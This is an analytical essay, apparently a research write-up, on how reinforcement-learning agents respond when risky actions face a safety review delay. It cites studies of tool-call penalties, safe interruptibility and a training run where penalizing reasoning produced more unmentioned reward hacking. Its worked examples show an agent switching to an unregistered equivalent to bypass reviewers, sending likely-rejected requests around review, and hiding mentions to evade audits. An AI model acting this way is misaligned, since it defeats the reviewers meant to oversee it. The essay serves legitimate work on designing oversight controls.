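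A penalty per call differs from a delay because the designer writes the penalty into the reward, whereas a delay lowers the reward only if the training process counts time. A delay can also make the result of a call out of date, which a penalty doesn't do. In addition, the model can often use its own knowledge instead of searching, but knowledge can't replace deleting a volume when an agent needs disk space. These experiments test whether a model uses an action less when each use lowers its reward. They don't show how many hours of delay would have the same effect.

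Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, introduced OTC-PO, a method that gives no reward for a wrong answer and reduces the reward for a correct one as the number of tool calls rises. In one version, with a limit of four calls, a correct answer earns 1 with no calls, about 0.87 with one, 0.71 with two and 0.5 with four. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, a delay of about 2.8 steps reduces a reward as much as the first call does. When they instead added a separate reward for making few calls, rather than multiplying the reward for a correct answer, the model increased its reward by making fewer calls without getting the answer right.

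When rewarded only for correct answers, a model with 7 billion parameters made 3.28 searches per question on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. When trained with OTC-PO, it made 1.04, and its accuracy stayed at about 45%. Under the same training algorithm, OTC-PO reduced the searches of a model with 3 billion parameters from 1.74 to 1.01, but accuracy fell from 40.3% to 35.5%. The smaller model seems to have skipped some searches it needed.

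The search experiment also changed the prompt slightly, telling the model to call tools only when necessary, so the penalty on tool calls may not explain the whole fall. An experiment with code as the tool left the prompt unchanged. In it, a 7-billion-parameter model's calls on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school pupils, fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per problem, while accuracy stayed at 36.7%. This is better evidence that the penalty itself reduces calls, though the competition has only 30 problems.

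Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, warn that strong penalties early in training may stop a model from exploring tools, so that it learns to avoid them instead of learning when they help. They argue this but do not measure it. In their method, the penalty depends on how often the model answers a question correctly. With their standard settings, one extra tool call takes about 63% off the reward for a correct answer if the model always gets that question right, but about 16% if it fails three times in four. The model also makes at least two of its 16 attempts at each question without tools, which shows whether it needed them.

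Removing this charge while keeping the rest of the method gives a fairly clean test of its effect. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, searches rose from 1.99 to 3.49 per question, and accuracy fell slightly. The effect was much smaller on a mathematics benchmark, where calls rose only from 1.03 to 1.06. Chen and colleagues also found that a moderate charge improved results, while very large ones could lower accuracy.

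The threshold formula predicts that a penalty on an action should first eliminate its use where the agent has a good alternative. *AdaTIR* (Fang and Sun, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model, whose tool calls fell by 97.6% on GSM8K (primary-school arithmetic problems) but by only 28.2% on the harder 2024 AIME. Accuracy rose on both. Part of the difference comes from the study's design, which penalized calls only when the model had answered correctly and was getting that problem right more than a fifth of the time.

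With no tool calls allowed, their model also beat the model trained without the charge by 4.8 percentage points on the 2024 AIME. Practice without the tool seems to have made the model better at solving problems without it. An agent under a safety delay could similarly get better at the alternative action, S. If practice raised the value of S from 7 to 8, the delay at which the agent should abandon R would fall from 7 steps to 5. The agent might also keep using S for some time after the delay ended.

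Fang and Sun identify one reason a tiny penalty can have a large effect. They used GRPO, a training algorithm in which the model attempts the same task several times. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the difference by the spread of scores in the group. It then reinforces the attempts that scored above average and discourages the rest. Suppose all eight attempts are correct, but four use a tool and lose 0.01. The scores are 1 and 0.99, and after the division the differences become +1 and −1, as they would with a penalty of 0.5. Training then pushes the model away from correct answers that used the tool. If the reward penalized waiting time, a very short delay could have the same effect wherever R and a faster action completed the task equally well.

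*CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) sets the penalty for calls before training begins. A judge model estimates how many calls each task needs. The reward for a correct answer rises by up to 50% if the agent makes fewer calls than that, and falls by up to 50% if it makes more. Repeated calls count double, and missing required evidence adds a further penalty. A "low" or "high" effort tag in the prompt tells the model how large the penalty per call will be, and the penalty is larger with the low tag.

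The test used 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of long tasks that need web searches, files and code. Without the training, a 9-billion-parameter model made 8.26 calls per question and succeeded on 40.2% of questions. After the training, it made 3.42 calls and succeeded on 39.8% with the low tag, and made 4.44 calls and succeeded on 43.8% with the high tag. A judge model classed most of the calls that disappeared under the low tag as waste: 58% were repeats and another 20% added no new information. It considered the remaining 21% or so necessary.

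The two tags are weak evidence of how use falls as the penalty rises. When Ye and colleagues trained a version with the same penalty for both tags, it still made 4.07 calls with the low tag and 4.91 with the high one. The low tag also includes an instruction to prefer fewer calls, which seems to account for most of the gap between the tags.

They also trained their own version of OTC-PO on models of three sizes. The 27-billion-parameter model fell to 0.01 calls per attempt after step 300, and in a longer run it stopped making calls altogether and succeeded less often during training. The two smaller models did not collapse. OTC-PO under GRPO compares the number of calls in each correct attempt with the fewest that have led to a correct answer, so the standard gets stricter as the model finds solutions with fewer calls. Once every attempt in a group makes no calls, the group also provides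 no evidence of what a call would have achieved. *CARE-PO* adds a successful attempt that did use tools to every group, and its models kept making calls at all three sizes. The collapse is the best evidence so far that a penalty on an action can make an agent avoid it well beyond the point where avoiding it helps.

Agents can also largely stop using an action when nothing penalizes its use. In *ParaVT* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about videos, tool calls fell from 2.5 per attempt to none within seven training steps in a run with no penalties. Penalizing the model for skipping the tools kept it calling them. In *OpenThinkIMG* (2025), a system for reasoning about images, calls fell from about 0.63 per sample to between 0.10 and 0.12 within 300 steps. The paper attributes this to the model learning to call tools only when they clearly helped. An experimenter who added a delay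 and saw the agent stop using the delayed action would therefore need a matching run without the delay to tell whether the delay was the cause.

One experiment comes closer to a real delay because it penalizes elapsed time. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to hand parts of a task to other models and tools, and deducted from the reward for a correct answer based on the money and time used. Across two benchmarks, the trained model averaged 8.2 minutes per task, while the model it started from averaged 18.3 minutes with the same tools and answered fewer questions correctly. The training also rewarded correct answers, low spending and respect for users' preferences, so it is unknown how much of the reduction in time came from the time penalty.

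Su and colleagues scale the time penalty by comparing each attempt's time with the fastest and slowest attempts in the same batch. A safety delay that every attempt goes through adds the same amount to all of their times, so it cancels out. The penalty would therefore push the model to avoid the delay only after at least one attempt had finished without it.

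## The view that agents switch to an equivalent that is not delayed

The threshold of 7 steps applies to an agent that can choose only between the risky action R and the safe action S. When the agent can also use U, the unregistered equivalent that earns 9 without a wait, a delay on R still makes it stop choosing R, but it switches to U instead of S, so the database volume is deleted anyway.

### Three steps are enough

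R is worth 9.03 with a delay of 2 steps and 8.57 with a delay of 3, so the agent switches to U when the delay reaches 3 steps. It never switches to S, because U is worth more than S however long R is delayed. The table compares this with a register that also delays U.

| Delay | R | U without delay | U with the same delay | S | Best choice if only R waits | Best choice if both wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
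| 0 steps | 10 | 9 | 9 | 7 | R | R |
| 2 steps | 9.03 | 9 | 8.12 | 7 | R | R |
| 3 steps | 8.57 | 9 | 7.72 | 7 | U | R |
| 6 steps | 7.35 | 9 | 6.62 | 7 | U | R |
| 7 steps | 6.98 | 9 | 6.29 | 7 | U | S |

The switching formula is the same as before, with the value of U in place of the value of S. The agent should leave R when the delay exceeds ln(V_U/V_R)/ln γ, which is ln 0.9/ln 0.95, or about 2.05 steps. A shorter delay triggers the switch when U is worth more. If U earned 9.9, a one-step delay would be enough, and if it earned 7.5, the agent would stay with R until the delay reached 6 steps. Delaying R alone makes the agent switch to S only if U is worth less than S.

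With U available, the agent stops using R at a delay of 3 steps, rather than the 7 it takes without U, but it deletes as many volumes as before. An engineer who counted only uses of R would think the delay was very effective.

It would also be deleting them without review. In this example, lengthening the delay from 2 steps to 3 makes the control worse. A reviewer can look at every deletion when the delay is 2 steps but receives no requests when it is 3, even though the longer delay allows more time for each one.

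Cancellations make the agent switch at a shorter delay. The original example had no cancellations. If reviewers cancel 5% of requests and a cancelled request earns nothing, then with γ = 0.95 the value of R falls as much as it would from one extra step of delay. The agent therefore switches to U at a delay of 2 steps instead of 3. If reviewers cancel 10%, it switches at a delay of 1 step.

More troublingly, an agent that can predict which requests reviewers will cancel could send those requests around review, even though most requests might still go through it. With a delay of one step, a request that is sure to pass is worth 9.5 through R, so the agent uses R. A request with a 50% chance of cancellation is worth only 4.75 through R, so the agent uses U instead. This follows from the arithmetic of the example, but no experiment seems to have tested it.

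### Delaying or penalizing the equivalent

Adding U to the register restores the result of the two-action example. When R and U have the same delay, R is again better than U, and S becomes the best choice at a delay of 7 steps. The two delays don't need to be equal, because U starts from a lower value. A delay of 5 steps is enough to bring U below S, while R needs 7.

However, the register has to cover every equivalent worth more than S. If another way to delete the volume earns 8, delaying R and U only moves the agent to that third route, where it earns a little less and still deletes the volume. How to define a register that includes such routes is a design question.

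An engineer could also leave U without a delay and penalize its use. Suppose an audit detects each use of U with probability p, and the training process then subtracts F from the reward. U is now worth 9 − pF on average. The agent should use it only if

V_U − pF > max(γᵈV_R, V_S)

where the right-hand side is the value of the better of the other two actions. If R has a delay of 7 steps or more, that value is 7, so the expected penalty pF has to exceed 2 to move the agent to S. An audit that catches one use in ten would need a penalty above 20, and an audit that catches one in a hundred would need a penalty above 200. With a delay of 5 steps, R is worth 7.74. An expected penalty above 1.26 then brings the agent back to R, where a reviewer can see what it does.

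Discounting weakens a late penalty just as it weakens a late reward. If the audit happens 20 steps after the deletion, the penalty counts for 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of its size. With a detection rate of one in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 56 instead of 20 to deter the deletion.

These calculations treat p as fixed, but an agent that can make U harder to detect could also keep using U and lower p.

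### The same problem with employees

In economics, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) treats the substitution problem more generally. It models a worker who divides effort between several tasks, when the employer can measure some of the results better than others. The worker receives a fixed sum plus a rate of pay for each measured result, and chooses how much effort to put into each task to maximise pay minus the personal cost of the effort.

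In the main version of the model, that cost depends only on the worker's total effort, so an hour spent on one task raises the cost of an hour on any other. The worker divides effort best when a little more of it would bring the same extra reward on every task they do. If the employer raises the rate for one task, extra effort on that task brings more reward, so the worker moves effort to it from the others.

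Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of paying teachers based on test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Another example is a factory that pays by the piece, where workers may produce more but at lower quality, or wear out shared machines. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage can be the best contract in such cases, even when the employer can measure some of the output well.

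The same argument applies in reverse to a safety delay, which lowers the reward for R. The agent then puts its effort into whatever now earns the most reward, whether or not the engineer can measure it. A reinforcement-learning agent doesn't find effort burdensome, but the limited number of steps in an episode forces a similar choice between tasks. The model's conclusions don't depend on the worker disliking risk. This matters because a standard reinforcement-learning agent maximises its average return and ignores risk.

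An agent would probably switch further than a teacher would. Teaching to the test and encouraging curiosity produce different things, so a teacher will usually keep doing some of both. Because R and U do the same job, the agent has no reason to keep using both and can switch completely.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that an incentive on one activity becomes less desirable as competing activities become harder to measure. For an engineer who can't see U, this supports a short delay on R. In the example, a delay of 1 or 2 steps keeps the agent on the route that reviewers can see, if they can finish their review in that time. The paper's other remedy is to restrict the competing activity. Employers limit outside work most strictly when they can't measure the work they want, and an engineer could similarly remove the access token that makes U possible.

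All this is theory about a model of work. The evidence the paper cites is about which contracts firms choose. For example, electronics companies tend to employ their own sales staff when some of the work is hard to measure. This evidence fits the theory, but it doesn't measure how much workers shift their effort.

A delay on a Canadian stock exchange offers a real-world comparison, though the results are mixed. In September 2015, TSX Alpha began holding most orders for a random 1 to 3 milliseconds, while traders could still use other exchanges. According to the financial news site Mondo Visione, the delay exempted "post-only" orders, which can add an offer to the market but can't accept an existing one. The Bank of Canada's *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (2018) found no evidence that the redesign affected trading costs across the market or drew an appreciable share of retail orders from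 competing exchanges. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2016) found that costs across the market rose for traders who accept existing offers. Alpha changed its fees at the same time, so either result is hard to attribute to the delay, and neither directly measures how many traders left to avoid it.

### A penalty that removed the words but not the shortcuts

The closest evidence from AI training involves a penalty on what a model writes. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. They also sometimes take shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task as intended (reward hacking). *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of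 shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes the 61% as a fall in the frequency of terms related to hacking, so it does not measure the number of shortcuts. Features of the model's solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 at the start would have become 126 by the end. Silent shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

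Google also examined a comparable run with the model's reasoning hidden. In that run, wording related to hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in wording. The comparison doesn't show what caused the 26% rise, since a model may find more shortcuts simply by training for longer. The run was also small, and Google did not use it for any production model.

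The result applies to delays in one important respect. Training penalized a sign of the shortcut instead of the shortcut itself, and the model then took the shortcut without the sign more often. A register also identifies actions by a sign, the name of a tool or command. If U does the same job as R under another name, but R lowers the agent's reward, training creates a similar pressure towards U.

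Google's penalty also lowered the reward directly, as the charges for tool calls did, whereas a delay may not. A model can easily leave out a few words, and can do it a little more often after each update, but an agent has to find U, which is a different command and may work less well. Google's result is evidence that training can separate an effect from its penalized sign, but it can't be used to estimate how long a delay would have to be to make an agent switch to U.

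It is more directly relevant to penalties on U. Suppose an engineer deliberately did what Google did by accident, and penalized the agent whenever its reasoning mentioned using U to avoid the wait. The agent could then earn more by using U without mentioning the wait, which would lower the detection probability p.

More training wouldn't necessarily solve the problem either. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of simple test environments from 2017, for language models. It found that reinforcement learning did not correct the models' reward hacking, and it attributed the problem to optimizing a proxy, a reward that only approximates what the designer wants. The paper did not study delays, but the example with three actions has the same structure. An agent that has settled on U has no reason to move to S, because U earns more.

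### Finding the equivalent

Suppose an agent in training has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying U in each episode. The chance that it has tried U at least once is 63% after 1,000 episodes and over 99% after 5,000.

One try may not be enough to make the agent prefer U. If a Q-learning agent's estimate for U starts at zero and each use moves it a tenth of the way towards 9, the estimate passes 7 only after 15 uses. If the agent uses U once every 1,000 episodes, that takes about 15,000 episodes. Until then, an agent facing a delay of 7 steps or more on R would choose S, and an engineer who stopped the test early would conclude that the delay had worked.

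Language models probably find equivalents much sooner, because they already know several ways to do most jobs on a computer when reinforcement learning begins. They may not need to learn from the delay at all, and nothing suggests that the agent in the PocketOS case did.

A direct test would train agents with a slow R, a fast U and a safe S, then count deletions by every route, because the count for R would fall to zero whether agents moved to U or to S. The test would also need runs without U to show how many agents would otherwise have chosen S.

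### When switching is harmless

Switching to a faster action is harmful only if the faster action does the same damage. Di Gioia (2026), in *Cognitive Friction*, simulates a case where the designer wants the agent to switch. A planner has to work out which of five deadly illnesses a patient has while the patient's condition gets worse. It can order an MRI scan, which takes 45 steps, or a blood test, which takes 5, and it can repeat either one.

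Before each test, the planner gives every option a score:

score = expected information − 0.01 × (0.8 × network load + 0.5 × time)

The expected information is the average amount by which the test would reduce the planner's uncertainty about the illness. Network load is the demand the tests place on the hospital's systems, and time includes the time already spent and the wait for the next result. The planner picks the test with the highest score and stops when no test scores above zero.

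In all 200 simulated cases, this planner, which counted costs, ordered the blood test first. A version that considered only expected information always ordered the MRI first. Both always reached the right diagnosis, but the first planner took 14.5 steps on average and the second took 114.5. The patient's condition at the end averaged 93.0 out of 100 with the first planner and 56.8 with the second. This isn't a separate benefit, because the simulated patient's condition depends only on how much time has passed.

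The saving came mainly from the choice of test. Di Gioia also tried a planner that stopped at about the same level of uncertainty as the planner that counted costs but kept ordering MRIs, and it still took 102.6 steps.

When the planner counted time, it still took the tools' quality into account. In further simulations with randomly generated tools, its first choice was not the fastest tool in 76% of cases with 5 tools and 90% with 20. This fits the three-action example, where the agent moves to U only if U is good enough.

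In a second simulation, about identifying attacks on a computer network, the planner replaced a 60-step forensic search with a 4-step scan. This is weaker evidence about delay than it first appears, because the planner was also penalized for network load. At the first step, the score for the forensic search included a penalty of 0.945 for load and only 0.27 for time, so the load may have mattered more than the wait.

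The planner also learned nothing. Di Gioia set the weights on load and time by hand, and the planner calculated its choices from them. The simulation shows how a planner behaves when waiting is penalized, but not whether reinforcement learning would lead an agent to penalize waiting to the same degree.

A penalty set by hand can also be too high. Di Gioia applied a similar rule to the language model GPT-4.1, which had to answer questions about invented countries and people and could look up documents about them. With a fixed penalty per search, it searched on 63% of the questions and got 50% exactly right, compared with 82% when it always searched.

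The simulated blood test is a good substitute because it leads to the same diagnosis without the long wait or heavy load. A safety delay could work equally well if the fast alternative kept the useful part of R without the harm. For example, an agent that needs disk space might move an old volume to cheaper storage, from which somebody could still restore it. An engineer would want the agent to make that switch and would have no reason to put the move on the register.

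## The view that agents plan around the wait

The comparisons so far assume that the agent asks for R only when it needs it. An agent that expects a delay can also ask for R early, do other work until R takes effect, or organize the task so that it needs R less often. An engineer would usually prefer the first two to switching to U, because the reviewer still sees every risky action.

### Asking early

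Suppose the agent can tell k steps ahead that it will need R. If it asks at once, the wait that remains when the need arises, called the effective delay, is max(0, d − k). With a delay of 7 steps and 5 steps of notice, the effective delay is 2 steps, and R is worth 9.03, slightly more than U and well above S.

| Notice (k) | Effective delay | Value of R | Best choice with U available | Best choice without U |
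|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 7 steps | 6.98 | U | S |
| 1 step | 6 steps | 7.35 | U | R |
| 4 steps | 3 steps | 8.57 | U | R |
| 5 steps | 2 steps | 9.03 | R | R |
| 7 steps | 0 steps | 10 | R | R |

The agent needs at least d − 2 steps of notice to prefer R to U. With a 48-hour delay and one-hour steps, that is 46 hours. An agent that runs a weekly clean-up could plan that far ahead, but a coding agent that finishes its job in an hour could not.

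The formula applies to non-blocking delays. Under a blocking delay, an agent that asked early would spend the notice period waiting instead of working.

It also assumes that the agent is sure it will need R. Suppose instead that the need arises with probability q, and that the agent loses c points whenever it has to withdraw an unnecessary request. Without U, and with 5 steps of notice, asking early gains 2.025 points over S if the need arises. The agent should therefore ask early when

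2.025q > c(1 − q)

If the penalty for a withdrawal is 1 point, the agent should ask early for R only if it is at least about 33% likely to need it. The threshold falls to about 5% if the penalty is 0.1 points, and with no penalty the agent should ask whenever there is any chance of needing R. When U is available, asking early gains only 0.025 points over using U. With a withdrawal penalty of 0.1 points, the agent should then ask early only if the need is more than 80% likely, and otherwise wait and use U.

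To discover this policy in training, an agent would have to make requests before they were useful and collect the reward many steps later. No experiment seems to have tested whether agents learn to do this under a safety delay.

### Early calls to harmless tools

Engineers have built early requests into the software around language models. Bai, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *SPORK*, found that waiting for tools took up 16–37% of running time in their tests. Their system works as follows:

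1. The model starts to reason about its next step.
2. A parallel copy of the model skips the reasoning and writes the tool call straight away.
3. If the copy is confident about which tool to use, the system sends its call while the original is still reasoning.
4. When the original writes its own call, the system compares the two. It uses the early result only if the tool and every detail match, and otherwise sends the original's call as usual.

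On GAIA, this cut the median time per question from 34.7 to 31.2 seconds for a model with 32 billion parameters. The 95th-percentile time fell from 131.9 to 108.1 seconds. On simulated airline bookings, the average speedup was 1.09 times when tools took half a second and 1.18 times when they took five seconds.

The notice in these tests was at most the time the model spent reasoning, between 2 and 20 seconds. That can cover most of the wait for a five-second search but makes no practical difference to a 48-hour hold.

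The early calls also show how much of a call can be predicted in advance. At the start of the reasoning on GAIA, the copy named the right tool 98.3% of the time but got all the details of the call right only 7.6% of the time. The second figure rose to 61% when the copy could read the first 80% of the reasoning, and to 97.5% when it could read all of it.

SPORK needs no training, so it doesn't show that an agent would learn to call tools early. It also makes early calls only to tools that read information, such as web search, because a wrong call to them does no damage.

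### Requests that reach the reviewer too soon

An agent that learned to ask early for approval of a risky action would send requests to the reviewer before the facts were settled. This is an inference, since no study seems to have measured it. The GAIA figures suggest that a very early request would usually name the right kind of action but often get the details wrong. A wrong detail in a search wastes a call, but in a deletion it could remove the wrong volume. The agent would probably do better than SPORK's copy, which has to write its call with almost no reasoning. Even so, a reviewer may not be able to tell that the agent is still undecided, and an approval may be out of date by the time the agent needs it.

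If the penalty for withdrawing a request is small, an agent could also learn to request many deletions it probably won't need. Suppose it manages 20 volumes without access to U, each volume has a 10% chance of needing deletion, and each withdrawal carries a penalty of 0.1 points. The threshold for making a request is about 5%, so the agent should request all 20 deletions and later withdraw about 18 of them. The reviewer would then receive ten requests for every deletion that was needed. If the agent failed to withdraw an unneeded request, the deletion would go ahead with the reviewer's approval.

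Sending calls early wastes some requests. When Bai and colleagues ran a test on 155 simulated customer-service tasks without the confidence check, 154 early calls turned out to be unnecessary, or about one per task.

*Speculative Interaction Agents* avoids this problem for actions that change something. The model can draft such a call while the user is still speaking, but the system runs it only after the user has finished and the model has stopped editing its plan. A reviewer who saw calls only at that point would see the final version, but the agent would lose much of the time it gained by starting early.

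The system still saved time, because the model could reason and use read-only tools while it waited. Large commercial models ran 1.3–1.7 times as fast without extra training, and two models with 3 billion parameters ran 1.6–2.2 times as fast after training. The small models learned by imitating prepared examples, so their results are not evidence that a reward for speed would produce the same behavior.

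### Working during the wait

Suppose the agent faces the same choice at every step, the delay is non-blocking and there is no discounting. An agent that issues R at every step earns nothing for the first d steps. After that, it always has d requests pending and earns 10 per step, however long the delay is. Under a blocking delay of 7 steps, the same agent would earn only 1.25 per step.

If the run has a fixed length, the best policy changes near the end. In a run of 70 steps with a delay of 7, the agent should issue R for the first 63 steps and U for the last 7, because any later use of R would take effect after the run ended. That earns 693 points, compared with 630 for using U throughout. The unreviewed deletions would all come in the last tenth of the run, so an engineer who checked only the early part would miss them.

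Discounting with γ = 0.95 makes U better than R again at delays of 3 steps or more, because doing other work doesn't make the reward from R arrive any sooner.

The agent may also be unable to use all of the wait. In the earlier example with other work worth 3 points per step, R lost its lead over S at a blocking delay of one step. If the agent can do 80% of that work while it waits, it loses only 0.6 points per step of delay, and R stays ahead until the delay reaches five steps. Predicting the effect of a delay therefore depends partly on how well agents work during it.

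### How well language models use idle time

Most language-model agents have had little practice at planning around a wait. Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* that developers trained them to call a tool and then wait for the result. Their software runs several copies of a model at once and lets each one read the others' work as it appears. With it, existing Qwen models could follow live video, play video games and monitor a computer system without special training. The models could also write their own routines for working in parallel, but not yet reliably.

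*AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 712 sets of two or three unrelated tasks. After a tool call, the model received a notice that the result was not ready, and it could either wait or switch to another task. GPT-4.1 did best, completing 67% of the individual tasks but every task in only 38% of the sets. If successes were independent, a 67% rate would mean completing every task in 45% of the two-task sets and 30% of the three-task sets, so the low overall score partly reflects the requirement to complete every task. The scoring also required the model to make the expected calls in order.

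Shi and colleagues report that models did clearly worse with delayed results than with immediate ones. A frequent mistake was continuing a task before the result it depended on had arrived. An agent making this mistake under a safety delay might start filling disk space that a pending deletion had not yet freed. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may cope better.

A simpler use of idle time is to think ahead. *IdleSpec* (2026) prompts a model to draft possible next steps while a tool runs. The model writes some drafts in case the tool returns something useful and others in case it doesn't. Once the result arrives, the model can use the drafts or ignore them.

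One of the tests was a set of 22 machine-learning competitions in which tools ran for more than 12.5 times as long as the model reasoned. With these drafts, Gemini 2.5 Flash won medals in 10 competitions instead of 8. Its average accuracy on GAIA and FRAMES, a set of questions that need several searches, rose from 50.5% to 55.6%. Accuracy stayed at 50% on GAIA questions with little idle time and rose from 39% to 46% on those with the most.

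The benefit seems to come from the extra planning, since a smaller model did about as well when it planned after each result instead of during the wait, though that took longer. A delay could therefore make an agent slightly better at its task by giving it planning time it would not otherwise take. In *IdleSpec*, however, the model used that time because it was prompted to, not because it had learned to from a reward.

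### A model trained to work in parallel

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to run work side by side. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes how a main model learned to split a task between sub-agents, which are further copies of a model that each handle one part. Only the main model learned during this training, while the sub-agents stayed fixed. Its reward was

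r = λ₁r_parallel + λ₂r_finish + r_perf

- r_parallel is a bonus for creating sub-agents.
- r_finish is a bonus for subtasks that the sub-agents complete.
- r_perf measures success on the whole task.

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrank to zero during training, so by the end the reward depended only on success at the task. Moonshot added the first bonus because the main model could otherwise settle into doing everything itself, which the report calls serial collapse. The second bonus discouraged the main model from creating many sub-agents that did nothing useful.

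Training pushed the model to save time by limiting "critical steps", which are the main model's own steps plus, for each group of sub-agents running together, the steps of the slowest one. If the main model takes one step to start three sub-agents that then need 20, 25 and 30 steps, the total is 31 critical steps. A single agent doing the same work in sequence would need 75, so with a limit of 50, only the parallel version could finish. The training tasks were hard to complete in sequence within the limits, and the prompts contained no instruction to work in parallel.

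Both accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose during training, even as the bonuses shrank. The bonuses had first encouraged the model to work in parallel, but this suggests that it continued because doing so helped with the tasks. On WideSearch, a benchmark for collecting many facts from the web, the trained system reached the same accuracy 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. Kimi's announcement of the model reports an 80% cut in running time in internal tests. Both figures compare the model with and without sub-agents, so they reflect both the training and the software that runs the sub-agents.

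Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, calls this the clearest public example of such training. Codex and Claude Code also run agents in parallel, but their public documents don't disclose whether the models learned to coordinate them through reinforcement learning.

The Kimi result may not apply directly to a safety delay. Serial collapse suggests that an agent can fail to discover parallel work even when it would help, so an agent trained under a non-blocking delay might just learn to wait. Critical steps are also measured in actions rather than hours. A deletion held for 48 hours would count as a single step if the agent did nothing while it waited, so the limit on critical steps would give the agent no reason to start the deletion early.

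### How much time parallel work saves

In *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested ten main models on 400 tasks. To measure the time saved by working in parallel, they divided the total time of all model and tool calls by the time the task actually took. If the calls add up to 60 minutes and the task finishes in 20, this "parallelism gain" is 3.

Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once on average, but Gemini 3 Flash had the highest gain with only a moderate number. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the main model divides the work and avoids repetition and needless waiting. Their measure can exaggerate the time saved, because two sub-agents that run the same ten-minute search side by side produce a gain of 2 without saving any time.

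Kimi K2.5 also scored 12 out of 100 on the 50 tasks that *SwarmBench* took from WideSearch, compared with 79 on WideSearch in Moonshot's report. The scores are not directly comparable, because *SwarmBench* used different sub-agents and did not let the main model use tools. Still, the gap is a reason to doubt that a skill learned in one set-up will work equally well in another.

### Needing the slow action less often

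An agent can also reduce the loss per action by spreading a wait over several actions. Suppose a blocking delay of 7 steps keeps it from other work worth 1 point per step. The agent loses 7 points by waiting, more than R's 3-point advantage over S. If it submits three deletions in one request, it loses about 2.3 points per deletion, and R becomes the better choice again. The reviewer then has to judge three deletions at once.

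An agent could also reuse old volumes or create smaller ones, so that it rarely needs to free space. Language models penalized for tool calls during training dropped many repeated searches, but those experiments didn't test whether a model would reorganize a task in advance to avoid a slow action.

Some preventive steps would make the data safer, but others would have the same effect as deletion without being registered. For example, if the agent gives every new volume an expiry date, the system will later delete the data without any request for R.

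## The view that the learning algorithm decides whether the agent responds

The calculations so far assume that training finds the policy with the highest return. Some learning algorithms settle on a different policy when something intervenes between an agent's chosen action and its outcome. Two agents with the same rewards and delay can therefore learn different policies if their algorithms differ. The research behind this view is mostly about interruptions, where a person or program overrides the agent's action, so applying it to delays is an inference.

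### Two ways to learn from an interruption

Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and a robot that maximises its return learns to stay indoors, although its designers cared more about the boxes outside.

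They call an agent safely interruptible if, after enough training with interruptions, it acts as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. Whether an agent has this property can depend on a single term in its learning rule. Sarsa, like Q-learning, keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of each action's value. After an action that earns reward r and leads to state s′, both algorithms move the estimate part of the way towards a target:

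- Q-learning uses r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where a′ ranges over all the actions available in s′, so the target assumes that the agent will take the best one.
- Sarsa uses r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that actually comes next.

Suppose the robot has just gone outside, which earns no reward, and its day ends after one job. Its estimated value is 1 for carrying a box and 0 for being shut down. With γ = 0.95, Q-learning's target for going outside is 0.95, even if a person shuts the robot down a moment later. Sarsa's target is 0.95 in dry weather and 0 in rain, or 0.475 on average. Sorting boxes earns 0.6, so the robot goes outside under Q-learning and stays indoors under Sarsa.

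Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa is not. They fix Sarsa with a small change so that, when somebody interrupts the agent, it computes its target from an action its own policy would have picked instead of the imposed one.

The proof describes what happens after unlimited training, and it requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state. An agent can't learn what an action is worth if it never gets to finish that action, so the interruptions have to be random at first, although their probability can rise towards 1.

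A safely interruptible algorithm may also not be enough when several agents learn together. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking. The passenger in the front car often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but is afraid to brake when the other car is close behind. The rear car therefore learns to follow too closely.

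They show that agents that see only their own actions can learn from each other's interruptions in this way, even if each uses Q-learning. Removing the interrupted steps from the training data solves the problem if the agents can detect those steps. In a team where only one agent's deletions have to wait, the others could similarly learn to stop assigning deletions to that agent.

### Four objectives

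Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend this work to any change between the chosen action and the executed one. Their modified-action Markov decision process (MAMDP) adds to an ordinary MDP a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π. In an ordinary MDP, this is the policy's probability of choosing a. In a MAMDP, it could also represent the effect of a blocklist, a worn motor, or a supervisor who inspects the policy before letting it act.

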